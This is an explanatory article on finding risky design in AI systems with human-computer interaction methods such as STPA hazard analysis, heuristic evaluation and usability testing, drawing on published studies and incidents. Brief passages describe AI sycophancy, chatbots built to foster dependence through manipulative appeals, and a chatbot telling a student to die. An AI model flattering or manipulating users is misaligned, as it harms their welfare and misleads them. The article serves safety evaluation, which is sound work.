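# Finding risky design in AI systems through human-computer interaction methods

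## What makes the design of an AI system risky, and how can studying its users show it?

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. For most of its history, the field dealt with predictable machines, and its researchers looked mainly at usability, consistent interfaces and efficient work. According to *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), those older methods only partly cover the risks of AI to trust, control, fairness and safety. These methods are still the starting point. An HCI evaluation systematically judges a system by how people use it, or would use it, and what happens to them. AI developers more often test a model by giving it prompts and scoring the answers, with no user present.

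A fault can lie in the model, in the interface around it, or in the way people use the two together. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and a parent asks it about a children's painkiller. If the model returns the adult dose, the fault is in the model, and anyone who compares the answer with a dosing table will find it. If the model returns the right dose with a warning that it depends on the child's weight, but the page hides everything after the first line behind a small "more" link, the parent sees only the number and the fault is in the interface. Even if the answer and the page are both sound, hurried pharmacy staff may start copying the chatbot's answers onto labels, when its makers had assumed that a pharmacist would check each one. To find that fault, someone has to visit the pharmacy and see how the staff use the chatbot.

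Real incidents also vary in where the risk could have been controlled. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and examined three closely. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes, and the decisive control was over what the system would generate. A fourteen-year-old talked for months with a persona on the companion service Character.AI before his death by suicide. Such a case can occur without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so the researchers place the point of control in the interaction design. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The detector made an ordinary error, which became severe because of the escalation procedure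 around it. Across all the incidents, harm appeared more often alongside failures of deployment and governance, or misuse, than alongside model defects. However, the coders agreed only moderately on types of failure, and the researchers call this comparison provisional.

A risky design practice is a choice about a system's interface, behaviour or use that makes harm more likely, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, also leave intention out, partly because outsiders can seldom establish what a designer meant. This suits testers, who can observe how an interface affects people but not why someone designed it that way. The drawback is that the definition also covers honest mistakes and some features that people find useful.

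Their account of how design leads to harm starts from the affordance, the action that a feature suggests to a person. A button is a feature, the suggestion that one can press it is an affordance, and the order it sends is an outcome. A design can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. How strongly it does so depends on the person and the circumstances, so a hurried novice may feel pushed when a calm expert does not. If the system adapts to its users, their responses influence what it shows them next.

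An interaction harm arises from a person's exchanges with a system, often over time, and no single output reveals it. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why tests of isolated answers miss such harms. The behaviour may be compositional, meaning that each reply is harmless but the repetition does damage. For example, a companion app's "I missed you" is harmless once, but repeated every evening it may help to keep a user who has few other people to talk to from going out. The behaviour may also be emergent, appearing only after several turns.

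### Kinds of design fault

Design faults fall into roughly six kinds, and a product can have several at once. One is misplaced confidence, where a system presents its output with more certainty than its accuracy warrants. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the name "Autopilot" suggests more capability than Tesla's cars have, which can make drivers less watchful. Explanations can also mislead. In research that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, people associated the presence of an explanation with a capable system, whatever the explanation contained. Misplaced confidence usually leads to over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, while under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

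Hidden or confusing controls are easier to demonstrate. The same review includes a study of privacy in ChatGPT, conducted when users who wanted to keep their chats out of the training of future models had to either give up their chat history or find a request procedure buried in an FAQ page. None of the participants could do it. Documentation can also hide a control. Boeing left MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX, out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it because, as Shneiderman recounts, its designers believed it could not fail. He argues that deadly "human mistakes" are better seen as design failures. HCI researchers use the more neutral term "use error" for an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result neither the user nor the maker intended.

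AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending e-mail or making purchases on someone's behalf, add the problem of approval requests that users don't read. A user who has approved the last forty requests without trouble approves the next one too, so a human has formally approved an action that nobody checked. Removing the approval step doesn't solve the problem, because designs without friction encourage impulsive use.

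Manipulative appeals, often called dark patterns, steer people against their own interests, usually to the provider's benefit. Examples are repeated notifications to return to a conversation, and video players that hide the time and start the next clip on a countdown. Features that foster dependence overlap with dark patterns but don't have to trick the user. A human-like voice or talk of feelings can build attachment, and a user who finds comfort in a warm chatbot may put off seeking professional help. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' welfare, also encourages dependence.

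Some designs work well for most people but fail certain groups. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise safety tests for assuming that all users are alike, and cite research in which language models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. Designs can also fail children, who are more open to persuasion than adults, and the child who is harmed is often not the person who accepted the terms or chose the settings. These differences don't show up in an average score, so testers have to recruit people from the affected groups and look at their results separately.

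It is hard to establish how much harm these faults cause. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers about the traits they wanted in AI for particular tasks, such as being practical rather than imaginative. They then had a language model read news reports of 214 workplace incidents and judge whether the system had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident would have happened otherwise. By this measure, 179 incidents (83.6%) involved a mismatch that contributed to the harm. The clearest case is legal research, where lawyers wanted a practical tool and got one that invented court decisions. The researchers attribute the mismatch to developers' design choices in 73.6% of the mismatched tasks.

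Both percentages should be treated with caution. The most common mismatch was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted "precise", which is close to saying that the system got something wrong. The attribution to developers is based on a survey of 197 developers' preferences, not on records of how the failed systems were designed. The study supports asking about workers' needs early, but it is weaker evidence for the exact share of incidents that asking would prevent.

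### Three layers of safety evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team at Google DeepMind, divides safety evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system by itself, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study people using it. At the systemic impact layer, they look at its effects on the economy, public institutions and the natural environment.

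The framework's main example is misinformation. Capability tests can show how readily a system produces false statements. Evaluators have to study people to learn whether those statements mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product clearly marks synthetic content. Harm to public knowledge also depends on how people share information and on institutions that check facts, which studies of individual users don't cover. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the framework does not rank them.

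These layers do not correspond one to one with the three places where a fault can lie. Faults in the interface and in use both become apparent mainly at the human interaction layer, and a fault in any of the three places can have systemic effects.

Only evaluation at the human interaction layer shows what people do with an AI system's output. A classifier can flag a manipulative sentence, but researchers must measure people's decisions to find out whether the sentence changed them. Researchers must also observe users to learn whether a product works in practice, for whom, and whether people use it in ways its designers never planned. Good capability scores do not answer these questions. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) cites a medical study in which language models that did very well on a benchmark became less accurate once people used them.

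Evaluators have nevertheless neglected human interaction. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found few that studied human interaction or systemic impact. CREST's *The Growing Importance of AI Evaluation in Addressing Security Risks* puts the shares at 85.6% for capability, 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact. De Miguel Velazquez compares the small share for human interaction with an earlier finding that 69% of real-world AI harms occur at that layer. The comparison is rough because it sets published tests against reported incidents, and researchers have since begun to study interaction through chat logs and simulated conversations. Even so, the imbalance is too large to dismiss as a result of how the two were counted.

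Studies of users can also miss harm to people who don't use the system. The girls in Almendralejo never opened the app that harmed them, so no test of its users' experience would have included them.

### The methods

Most methods for studying how people use a system are older than generative AI, and several can start before there is anything to use. Newer tools speed up that early work. *RiskLens* (2026) describes one of them, Farsight, which retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt a developer is writing. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) offers 14 principles for experts to use when inspecting a system, and evaluators tried them on nine deployed agents. The table also includes red teaming because developers rely on it heavily, although it usually tests the model more than it studies users.

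| Method | When teams use it | Who takes part | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis: a structured search for ways a system could cause a loss | From the first concept, and again after major changes | Designers, engineers, safety specialists, people who know the setting | A list of hazards and of the safeguards each one needs |
| Heuristic evaluation: inspection against a short list of design principles | As soon as there is a sketch or a working screen | A few experts, no users | Breaches of the principles, often with suggested repairs |
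| Usability test | From early prototype to finished product | People like the intended users, working on set tasks | Use errors and the reasons behind them |
| Trust and reliance measures | Once people can receive advice from the system or a mock-up | Participants who see both right and wrong advice | Questionnaire scores for trust; rates of over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Seeded-error test: planting mistakes in the output on purpose | When the design counts on a person to check the output | Users in their normal checking role | The share of mistakes that people catch |
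| Simulated users: language models prompted to play people | Before human tests, or where those would be dangerous | Models, with people to check the realism | Patterns in long conversations, for confirmation with people |
| Red teaming: deliberate attempts to make the system behave badly | Before release and after updates | Specialist testers or recruited outsiders | Examples of failure under pressure |
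| Algorithm audit: repeated, planned querying | Mostly after release, often from outside the company | Auditors, sometimes with ordinary users | Patterns of behaviour, including unequal treatment |
| Field test: ordinary use in realistic conditions | In a pilot or limited release | People pursuing their own purposes | Unplanned uses and workarounds |
| Long user study | Over weeks or months | The same people, measured repeatedly | Changes in habits, mood or dependence |

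Teams use these methods for two purposes. Formative evaluation is meant to improve a design while it can still change, and summative evaluation is meant to show that the finished design is safe enough. In a formative test of the pharmacy chatbot, a researcher might watch a handful of parents, see three of them miss the folded warning, and have the page redrawn before the next group arrives. In a summative test, the team would keep the page fixed, recruit a larger and more varied group, and decide beforehand how many missed warnings are too many. A usability test can serve either purpose, but the results are not interchangeable. A few parents are enough to expose a bad link, but far too few to show that a rare and dangerous misreading will not occur. A summative test may reveal a serious fault after repairs have become expensive.

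Evaluators also have to decide which harms to look for. A safety risk, in the everyday sense, is the chance that a system will injure someone or cause a definite loss, for example through a wrong dose. A social harm falls on groups or institutions, and can build up even when the system works as its makers intended. Rauh and colleagues define safety broadly enough to cover both.

Companies are much more likely to tell investors about the risk of system failures than about risks to society. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in US securities filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Two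 incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its filings had disclosed the type of risk at issue when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not when a change in Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

Securities filings show what a company thinks investors need to know, so they are only indirect evidence of what it tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked directly at how evaluations are reported, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale of detail from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64.

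User tests reveal safety risks more readily than social harms, because the person endangered by a safety risk is often the one taking the test. A recruiter testing a tool that ranks job applicants may find it quick, clear and pleasant, but the applicants it unfairly marks down aren't part of the test. A tester has to compare the recruiter's decisions across groups of applicants, or include applicants in the study, to detect that harm.

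## What can a team find before any user tries the system?

A hazard analysis starts by listing what anyone affected by the system could lose, so it can include people who never use it, such as applicants whom a hiring tool marks down. Developers can also use software that suggests possible harms while they write a prototype, and experts can inspect the first sketches and screens. These methods usually cost less than a repair after release, but they produce predictions, some of which will be wrong.

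### Hazard analysis step by step

Safety engineers began to analyse hazards systematically in the 1940s. One of their early methods was Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through a product part by part. They score each way a part can fail from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. FMEA suits a bicycle tyre better than a large piece of software, which can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson therefore proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine. This idea led to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers have used STPA in aviation, nuclear power and space flight, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani,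 Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted it to AI.

Suppose a health insurer is planning a chatbot that asks members about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. In the first step of STPA, the team lists losses, meaning damage to anything that the people affected value. These might include death or injury, exposure of medical details, wasted emergency care and loss of members' trust. Rismani and colleagues advise that four to six losses are usually enough and ten is the limit.

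The team then names the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that a member with a medical emergency believes it is safe to stay at home. The analysis includes only things the team has some control over, such as the questions, the wording of the advice, the page layout and the link to a nurse's phone line. A slow ambulance would make the outcome worse, but the team leaves it out because the insurer doesn't run the ambulances.

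The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show control actions, such as instructions and limits, and upward arrows show feedback. The insurer's medical team is at the top and sets the rules for when the chatbot must recommend an ambulance. The chatbot advises the member, and the member's answers go back to the chatbot. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of whatever it controls. The chatbot's picture of the member consists of what the member has typed. The medical team's picture of the chatbot might come from a weekly accuracy report. The finished diagram is clearly missing an arrow from the member's eventual diagnosis back to the medical team. Without that feedback, the team has no regular way to find out if the chatbot tells people with heart attacks to go to bed.

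In the third step, the team asks how each control action could cause a hazard. The table shows the four possible ways for the advice to call an ambulance.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The chatbot recommends rest to a member who types "it feels like someone is sitting on my chest" | The rule looks for the words "chest pain" |
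| The controller gives it wrongly | The chatbot recommends an ambulance for ordinary heartburn | The team lowered the threshold after a complaint and never counted false alarms |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The advice appears after fifteen questions about medical history | The designers copied the order of a clinic's paper form |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The advice disappears when the member types another question | The page displays only the latest reply in full |

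A complete description of an unsafe control action includes the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because advice to rest is fine for a cold but dangerous for a heart attack.

The reasons in the table are loss scenarios, which the team works out in the fourth step by looking for faults in the controller's rules, its process model and the feedback it receives. People are controllers too, and their mental models can be wrong. A member who thinks that a doctor reads the chat may wait for a call that never comes. The team can turn each scenario into a requirement. For example, the chatbot could ask about emergency signs first, the ambulance advice could stay on the screen until the member dismisses it, and the page could state that no doctor is reading. Scenarios also make good tasks for later usability tests. STPA doesn't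 estimate probabilities, so a scenario may be common or extremely rare.

### What changes when the system uses AI

Rismani and colleagues call their version PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. It keeps the four steps but includes social losses, such as loss of privacy or justice, alongside injuries and poor performance. Analysts draw the system boundary around a process, such as preparing the data or using the product, because developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what a model learns. PHASE adds loss scenarios in which the system itself changes. Safeguards that were good enough at launch can become inadequate because of retraining, an update or a new use.

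Another change is that a component's place in the control diagram can depend on how people use it. The first of three case studies, for example, examined a Dutch hospital's model for predicting late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The hospital was running the model in the background and clinicians did not yet act on its alarms, so the researchers analysed its expected use. An alarm is feedback to doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system is above them in the diagram and in effect controls them, even if its official role is to support their decisions.

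The analysis found twelve unsafe control actions at this stage, including late alarms and alarms so frequent that doctors stop responding. An evaluation of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and still miss that a doctor might misunderstand an alarm and order the wrong test. A separate analysis of the training data found that some measurements may be in the records only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a model could learn to recognise that suspicion instead of the early signs of disease.

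The second case was an artificial pancreas, still at the research stage in Canada, in which a learning algorithm sets the insulin dose without anyone approving it. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions, mainly doses that were too large, too small or badly timed. The diagram also showed that the patient had no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the algorithm. If the glucose sensor gives a false reading, the algorithm calculates a dose for a condition the patient doesn't have.

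For the third case, the lead researcher interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, then analysed how image generators are built and how a film-maker might use one for storyboards. There were 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its safety filters and nine in use. Many came from poor coordination. For example, the ethics team may send its filter requirements too late, so the product team launches with old settings from a different product. Each of these three analyses took 10–12 hours, which seems modest for a product with millions of users.

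STPA can also expose a fault in an interface before anyone uses it. PHASE uses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as its worked example. A judge enters incorrect information about the defendant, and the program returns a score with no indication of the data's quality. A designer could add a check for missing or contradictory entries before any judge uses the program.

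The case studies show that an analyst can apply the method to very different AI systems. They are weaker evidence that it finds more than other methods do, because the same researcher led all three analyses, and an earlier comparison on image generators, which favoured STPA over FMEA, was also the team's own work. The evidence would be more convincing if independent teams analysed the same product with different methods and then tracked which hazards caused trouble in use. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists. They also note that arrows for control and feedback represent collaboration or social influence only crudely.

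### What stands in the way

Companies may not have the time or the people for such an analysis. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most liked the structure that STPA and FMEA would bring to their work but doubted that their employers would adopt either method. Product teams earn recognition for launches, which a risk assessment can delay. Where an ethics review was optional, some teams skipped it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person.

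Participants also could not always tell who was responsible for checking a component, the researchers who built it or the product managers who used it. The people who found a problem often had no power to fix it. Some assessments had to be finished within a month. People with relevant experience, such as members of an affected community, were rarely on the team, and finding and briefing them took time and money.

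Participants also questioned whether either method could work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. PHASE addresses this by analysing one use at a time. "People use the image generator" is too vague, but "a film-maker uses it to make a storyboard for a client" is specific enough for a team to ask who could stop a harmful image. A company whose model has thousands of uses must still decide which ones to analyse, and it may not think of the most dangerous one.

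The participants, none of whom had expertise in safety engineering, were giving first impressions. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and discussed each for about ten minutes more. The interviews are therefore better evidence about the companies' working conditions than about how well the methods perform. A team also cannot use either method to decide whether a product should exist at all. The researchers give the example of software that classifies people by gender. A hazard analysis might make it slightly safer, but would not settle the objection to automating that judgement.

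### Modelling what an interface does to its user

STPA covers the whole organisation and may treat the interface as a single arrow. Ibrahim and colleagues, who described how design features invite or discourage actions, also developed a model that focuses on the interface, called Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI). Like STPA, it borrows from control theory. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and adjusts the heater. In DECAI, the AI system takes the place of the thermostat, and the user takes the place of the room. The interface displays the AI's output and collects the user's response, and it can distort both.

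In slightly simplified notation, the model consists of three relations:

- O_shown = f_O(O, A(d₁))
- I_recorded = f_I(I, A(d₂))
- O(t+1) = f_AI(O(t), α · I_recorded(t))

O is the AI's raw output and I is the user's intended response. A(d₁) is the action that a display feature invites, and A(d₂) is the same for a feature that collects responses. In the first relation, the display shapes the output that users see. In the second, the available controls shape the response that the system receives. In the third, the next output depends on the last one and on the recorded response, with α setting how much the response counts. A team can use the equations to decide where to look for problems, but not to predict how much harm a design will do, because the functions are placeholders that nobody has measured.

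An analyst works through five stages:

1. Describe the users, including their knowledge, emotional state and surroundings.
2. List the design features and the actions they invite.
3. Predict the effect on users.
4. Ask how that effect could change with repeated use.
5. Find out how often the system updates, which usually requires inside information.

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate this with TikTok's "not interested" button, which users could reach only by tapping "share" or holding a finger on the screen. They suggest that many young people never find it. A teenager who dislikes a harmful video may therefore keep watching, and the system then counts the viewing time as interest and shows more such videos. In their second example, a chatbot with a human-looking profile picture and a typing indicator gives medical advice. They predict that people will trust it as they would a person, reveal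 more about themselves and check the advice less.

Both cases are hypotheses, and the researchers recommend experiments and longer studies to test them. For example, the insurer could build its symptom checker with and without the typing indicator and compare how many people look for a second opinion. DECAI is narrower than STPA because it includes only one user and one AI system. DECAI would help explain why a member trusts bad advice, but not what happens to other patients when needless calls tie up the ambulances.

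### Tools that suggest harms

A hazard analysis depends on people thinking of the right losses, and many developers never try. For *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) spoke to ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI prototypes. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts. The researchers designed Farsight to point out possible harms in the tool where people write their prompts. A small symbol warns of possible risks, and clicking on it opens a sidebar with reports of similar incidents and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. Another screen arranges the uses and harms in a tree that leads from each use to the people affected and then to the harms. The developer can add, edit and delete entries.

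The team tested Farsight with 42 Google employees. Each participant first listed possible harms from an e-mail summariser without help. They then examined a classifier for toxic text with either Farsight, a lighter version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's guide to harm modelling with a published list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.00 more. The average barely changed for those who had used the document (−0.14). In a separate comparison, 28 participants used one version of Farsight and the document on different tasks, and they identified about four more harms with Farsight. But that count included harms that the language model had written and the participant had only selected.

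Participants also changed how they searched. At first, most began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more began with who would use the product and for what, and those who had used the full version paid more attention to people affected indirectly. Some of the tool's suggestions prompted useful ideas. One was that employers might screen job applicants with the toxicity classifier, which led a participant to realise that this could undermine a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Other suggestions were far-fetched, such as scammers using a mathematics tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims.

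Developers who make early technical decisions often fail to explain them to colleagues who know the users better. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to address this problem. A developer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each stage from defining the problem to collecting feedback. A product manager and a designer then review the blocks with a checklist. They can also ask a language model to play people the system might affect, such as a teenager who uses a film recommendation service, and raise those people's concerns about the plan.

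The researchers formed six teams from 18 practitioners who did not know one another, and gave them scenarios adapted from real AI incidents. Participants identified an average of 5.6 harmful design choices with the full AI LEGO tool, compared with 1.9 using Google Docs and the Microsoft guide. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged the harms found with AI LEGO 15% more likely to occur, but no more severe. The difference in likelihood was modest, since the median rating was 3 out of 4 in both groups.

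### Is a longer list a better one?

Farsight also produced more harms without any significant difference in their average likelihood or severity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality stayed the same, but their ratings were so inconsistent that they could easily have missed a real difference. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated 989 harms, with three raters for each. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary received likelihood ratings of 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. The two raters in the AI LEGO study agreed more (0.53 for likelihood and 0.30 for severity) before they discussed their differences.

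Averages are also a poor guide to what a team needs. If a team adds one more serious harm and four trivial ones to a list of three serious ones, the average severity falls even though the list is now more useful. A long list isn't necessarily useful either, since it could consist of twenty variations on "users may receive wrong information." It would be more informative to check whether a list contains the harms that actually occur. Scenarios based on real incidents, like those in the AI LEGO study, make this possible, provided that the participants don't know the incidents and the language model hasn't learned about them in training.

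More suggestions can also make people less willing to act. Several users of Farsight complained that it offered no advice on prevention. One said it was "adding anxiety", and another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota" that such a tool might use up. The researchers compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop responding because so many alarms require no action. The researchers later added links to safety resources, which appear when users export their lists.

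A long list of harms is therefore most useful as a starting point. The insurer's team could generate fifty possible harms in an afternoon, group them into five or six losses and use STPA to find which design decisions could cause each loss. STPA takes longer than listing harms, but it produces requirements that someone can implement.

### Inspection by experts

The principles in a heuristic evaluation include keeping users informed about what the system is doing and letting them undo mistakes. Each evaluator works alone and usually goes through the interface twice, first to understand how it works and then to examine the details. They write down each problem and the principle it breaks. They combine their lists and rate the severity of each problem only after finishing their separate reviews, because people who discuss an interface too early tend to notice the same things. An evaluator of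 the symptom checker might find that members can't correct a wrong answer without starting again.

A single evaluator usually misses many usability problems. *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individuals found between 20% and 51% of the known problems on average. Nielsen later put the average over six projects at about 35% for one evaluator and roughly 75% for five. These percentages count only problems that someone eventually found, so the true shares are lower if everyone missed some. They also cover usability problems of every kind, so five evaluators may find less than three-quarters of the dangerous ones.

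The traditional principles barely cover systems that make uncertain guesses or change over time. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) proposes 18 guidelines for such systems, grouped by when they apply. At the start, the product should make clear what it can do and how well. During use, it should show relevant information and avoid reinforcing social biases. When it is wrong, users should be able to dismiss or correct it easily and find out why it acted as it did. Over time, it should adapt cautiously and tell users about changes. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to look for cases where 20 popular AI products followed or broke the guidelines.

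A team applying the guidelines to the symptom checker would ask questions that a general usability checklist could omit. Does the first screen state that the chatbot can't examine anyone? When symptoms are ambiguous, does the chatbot ask another question or refer the member to a nurse, or does it guess? Other checklists cover manipulative design, which outside auditors also look for.

Language models can carry out some of this inspection, but two studies from 2025 differ widely on how well. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh had a language model inspect two apps. It found 73% and 77% of the usability problems, while five experienced practitioners found 57% and 63%. The model was good at spotting layout faults, but it misinterpreted some interface components and had trouble with problems that involved more than one screen. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like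 Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots of a web system. It found only 21.2% of the problems that human experts had identified. It also found 27 problems the experts had missed and reported several that did not exist.

The two results are hard to compare because the studies used different interfaces and instructions, and because the low figure measures overlap with the experts' list. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. But people and models noticed different things in both studies, which is a good reason to use them together and have a person confirm what the model reports. Neither result shows how well a model would inspect long conversations with another AI system.

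Such conversations are difficult for human inspectors too. A checklist for fixed screens is designed for cases where all the evaluators see the same thing and a warning is either present or absent. A chatbot can give the warning in one reply and omit it from the next. If the symptom checker leaves out its emergency advice in one of every 50 conversations about chest pain, an evaluator who tries ten such conversations has an 18% chance of seeing the fault. Five evaluators who try ten each would together still miss it more than a third of the time. Evaluators who do see it may dismiss it as an accident.

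Checking some guidelines also requires information that isn't on the screen. An evaluator can see that a product displays a confidence level, but needs accuracy data to know whether that level is justified. Other faults appear only in long conversations, for example when a chatbot forgets an allergy that the user mentioned twenty messages earlier.

Evaluators can deal with part of this by applying the principles to saved conversations. The team writes a fixed set of situations and runs each one many times. The evaluators can then report a rate, such as how often the system advises calling an ambulance before asking any further questions. The team has to repeat the exercise whenever the model changes, because an update can alter the replies without changing how the page around them looks.

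## How does usability testing uncover dangerous mistakes?

In a usability test, researchers watch where users go wrong, which an expert inspecting a screen can only guess. Medical devices are the best example of this testing as a safety practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale and expects usability test results for some of them. The agency calls the field human factors engineering, which means applying knowledge about people's abilities and limits to design.

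Usability tests are meant to find use errors. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft that the agency has since replaced, narrows the general meaning of the term to errors whose result did or could cause harm and was not caused by device failure alone. A nurse who enters a dose of 50 instead of 5.0 because the decimal point is faint has made a use error. Sabotage is not a use error, and neither is deliberate recklessness that no reasonable design could prevent. Some deliberate actions can be hard to classify. If a nurse switches off an alarm because nine out of ten are false, a better design might well have prevented it.

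### Users, tasks and risks

Usability testing starts with a description of who will use the device, where, and with what training. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a set of draft recommendations, includes among an AI device's users the clinicians who read its output, the technicians who install and maintain it, and the administrators who may decide how it fits into patient care. FDA also wants manufacturers to describe how much of the work the device automates compared with usual care, which settings people can change, and how users know which settings they have selected.

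In *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction*, Oh, Kim and Jang (2026) tested a South Korean system whose alarm settings matter a great deal. Nurses in an intensive-care unit use it to watch several patients on one central screen. The software estimates each patient's risk of cardiac arrest from their age and vital signs, and displays it as a score from 0 to 100, updated every 30 minutes. In the test, a score above 40 set off a first alarm and a score above 70 set off a second, more urgent one. Nurses can change both thresholds.

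Next, the team lists everything users do with the device and works out what could go wrong at each step. They record this in a table called a use-related risk analysis. The table below follows the format in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), with some columns merged. Its three rows are illustrations for the Korean monitor and do not come from the manufacturer's analysis.

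| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation and harm | Critical? | Risk control | How to test the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the alarm thresholds to 40 and 70 | The nurse cannot find the setting, or enters 70 for the first alarm | A patient gets worse without an early warning; late treatment, possibly death | Yes | A labelled button beside the score; the active thresholds always on screen | The nurse changes the thresholds, then says which ones are active |
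| Judge how urgent an alarm is | The nurse takes a medium alarm for a low one | The nurse sees to another patient first; late treatment, possibly death | Yes | Colours that match the hospital's other monitors; the word "medium" beside the colour | Two alarms go off at once and the nurse chooses which to answer |
| Decide what to do about a low score | The nurse trusts the score although the patient looks ill | A wrong or outdated score delays the call to a doctor; possibly death | Yes | The age of the score beside the number; training to check the patient | The score is wrong and the patient's other signs show it |

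A critical task is one that would or could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all. FDA's table has a column for the severity of harm but none for its likelihood, so a task can be critical even if people rarely get it wrong. This is sensible for a new device, because until somebody has used it, estimates of how often people will make a particular mistake are little more than guesses. A team that has already done an STPA can copy the users' unsafe control actions into the second column. FDA expects manufacturers to update the table as they discover new risks during design.

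### Testing before and after the design is final

Formative tests can begin before the AI exists. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (Seelam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of perfusionists, who run the machine that replaces a patient's heart and lungs during surgery. Six described their work in interviews. Four commented on rough drawings of a display for AI advice. The researchers had left some fields blank so that participants could say what belonged there. Five then worked through surgical scenarios on an interactive prototype while thinking aloud, and succeeded at 84% of the tasks.

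Clinical experts on the team had written all the "AI" recommendations by hand, so the researchers could test three kinds of explanation without training a model: a decision tree, a table of probabilities, and a description of what would have to be different for another action to be right. Participants liked the decision tree best, but the most popular explanation is not necessarily the one that best helps a perfusionist notice bad advice. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, who may have been more favourable to AI than their colleagues.

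Thinking aloud helps the team connect a mistake with its cause. If a participant says "I'm looking for the alarm limits" while moving the pointer past the correct button, the button probably doesn't look like a button. The team changes the design and tests it again, preferably with people who haven't learned the old layout. Once the serious problems seem to be gone, the team finalizes the design and runs the summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. The participants should represent the real users, receive the same training, and work in realistic conditions without help.

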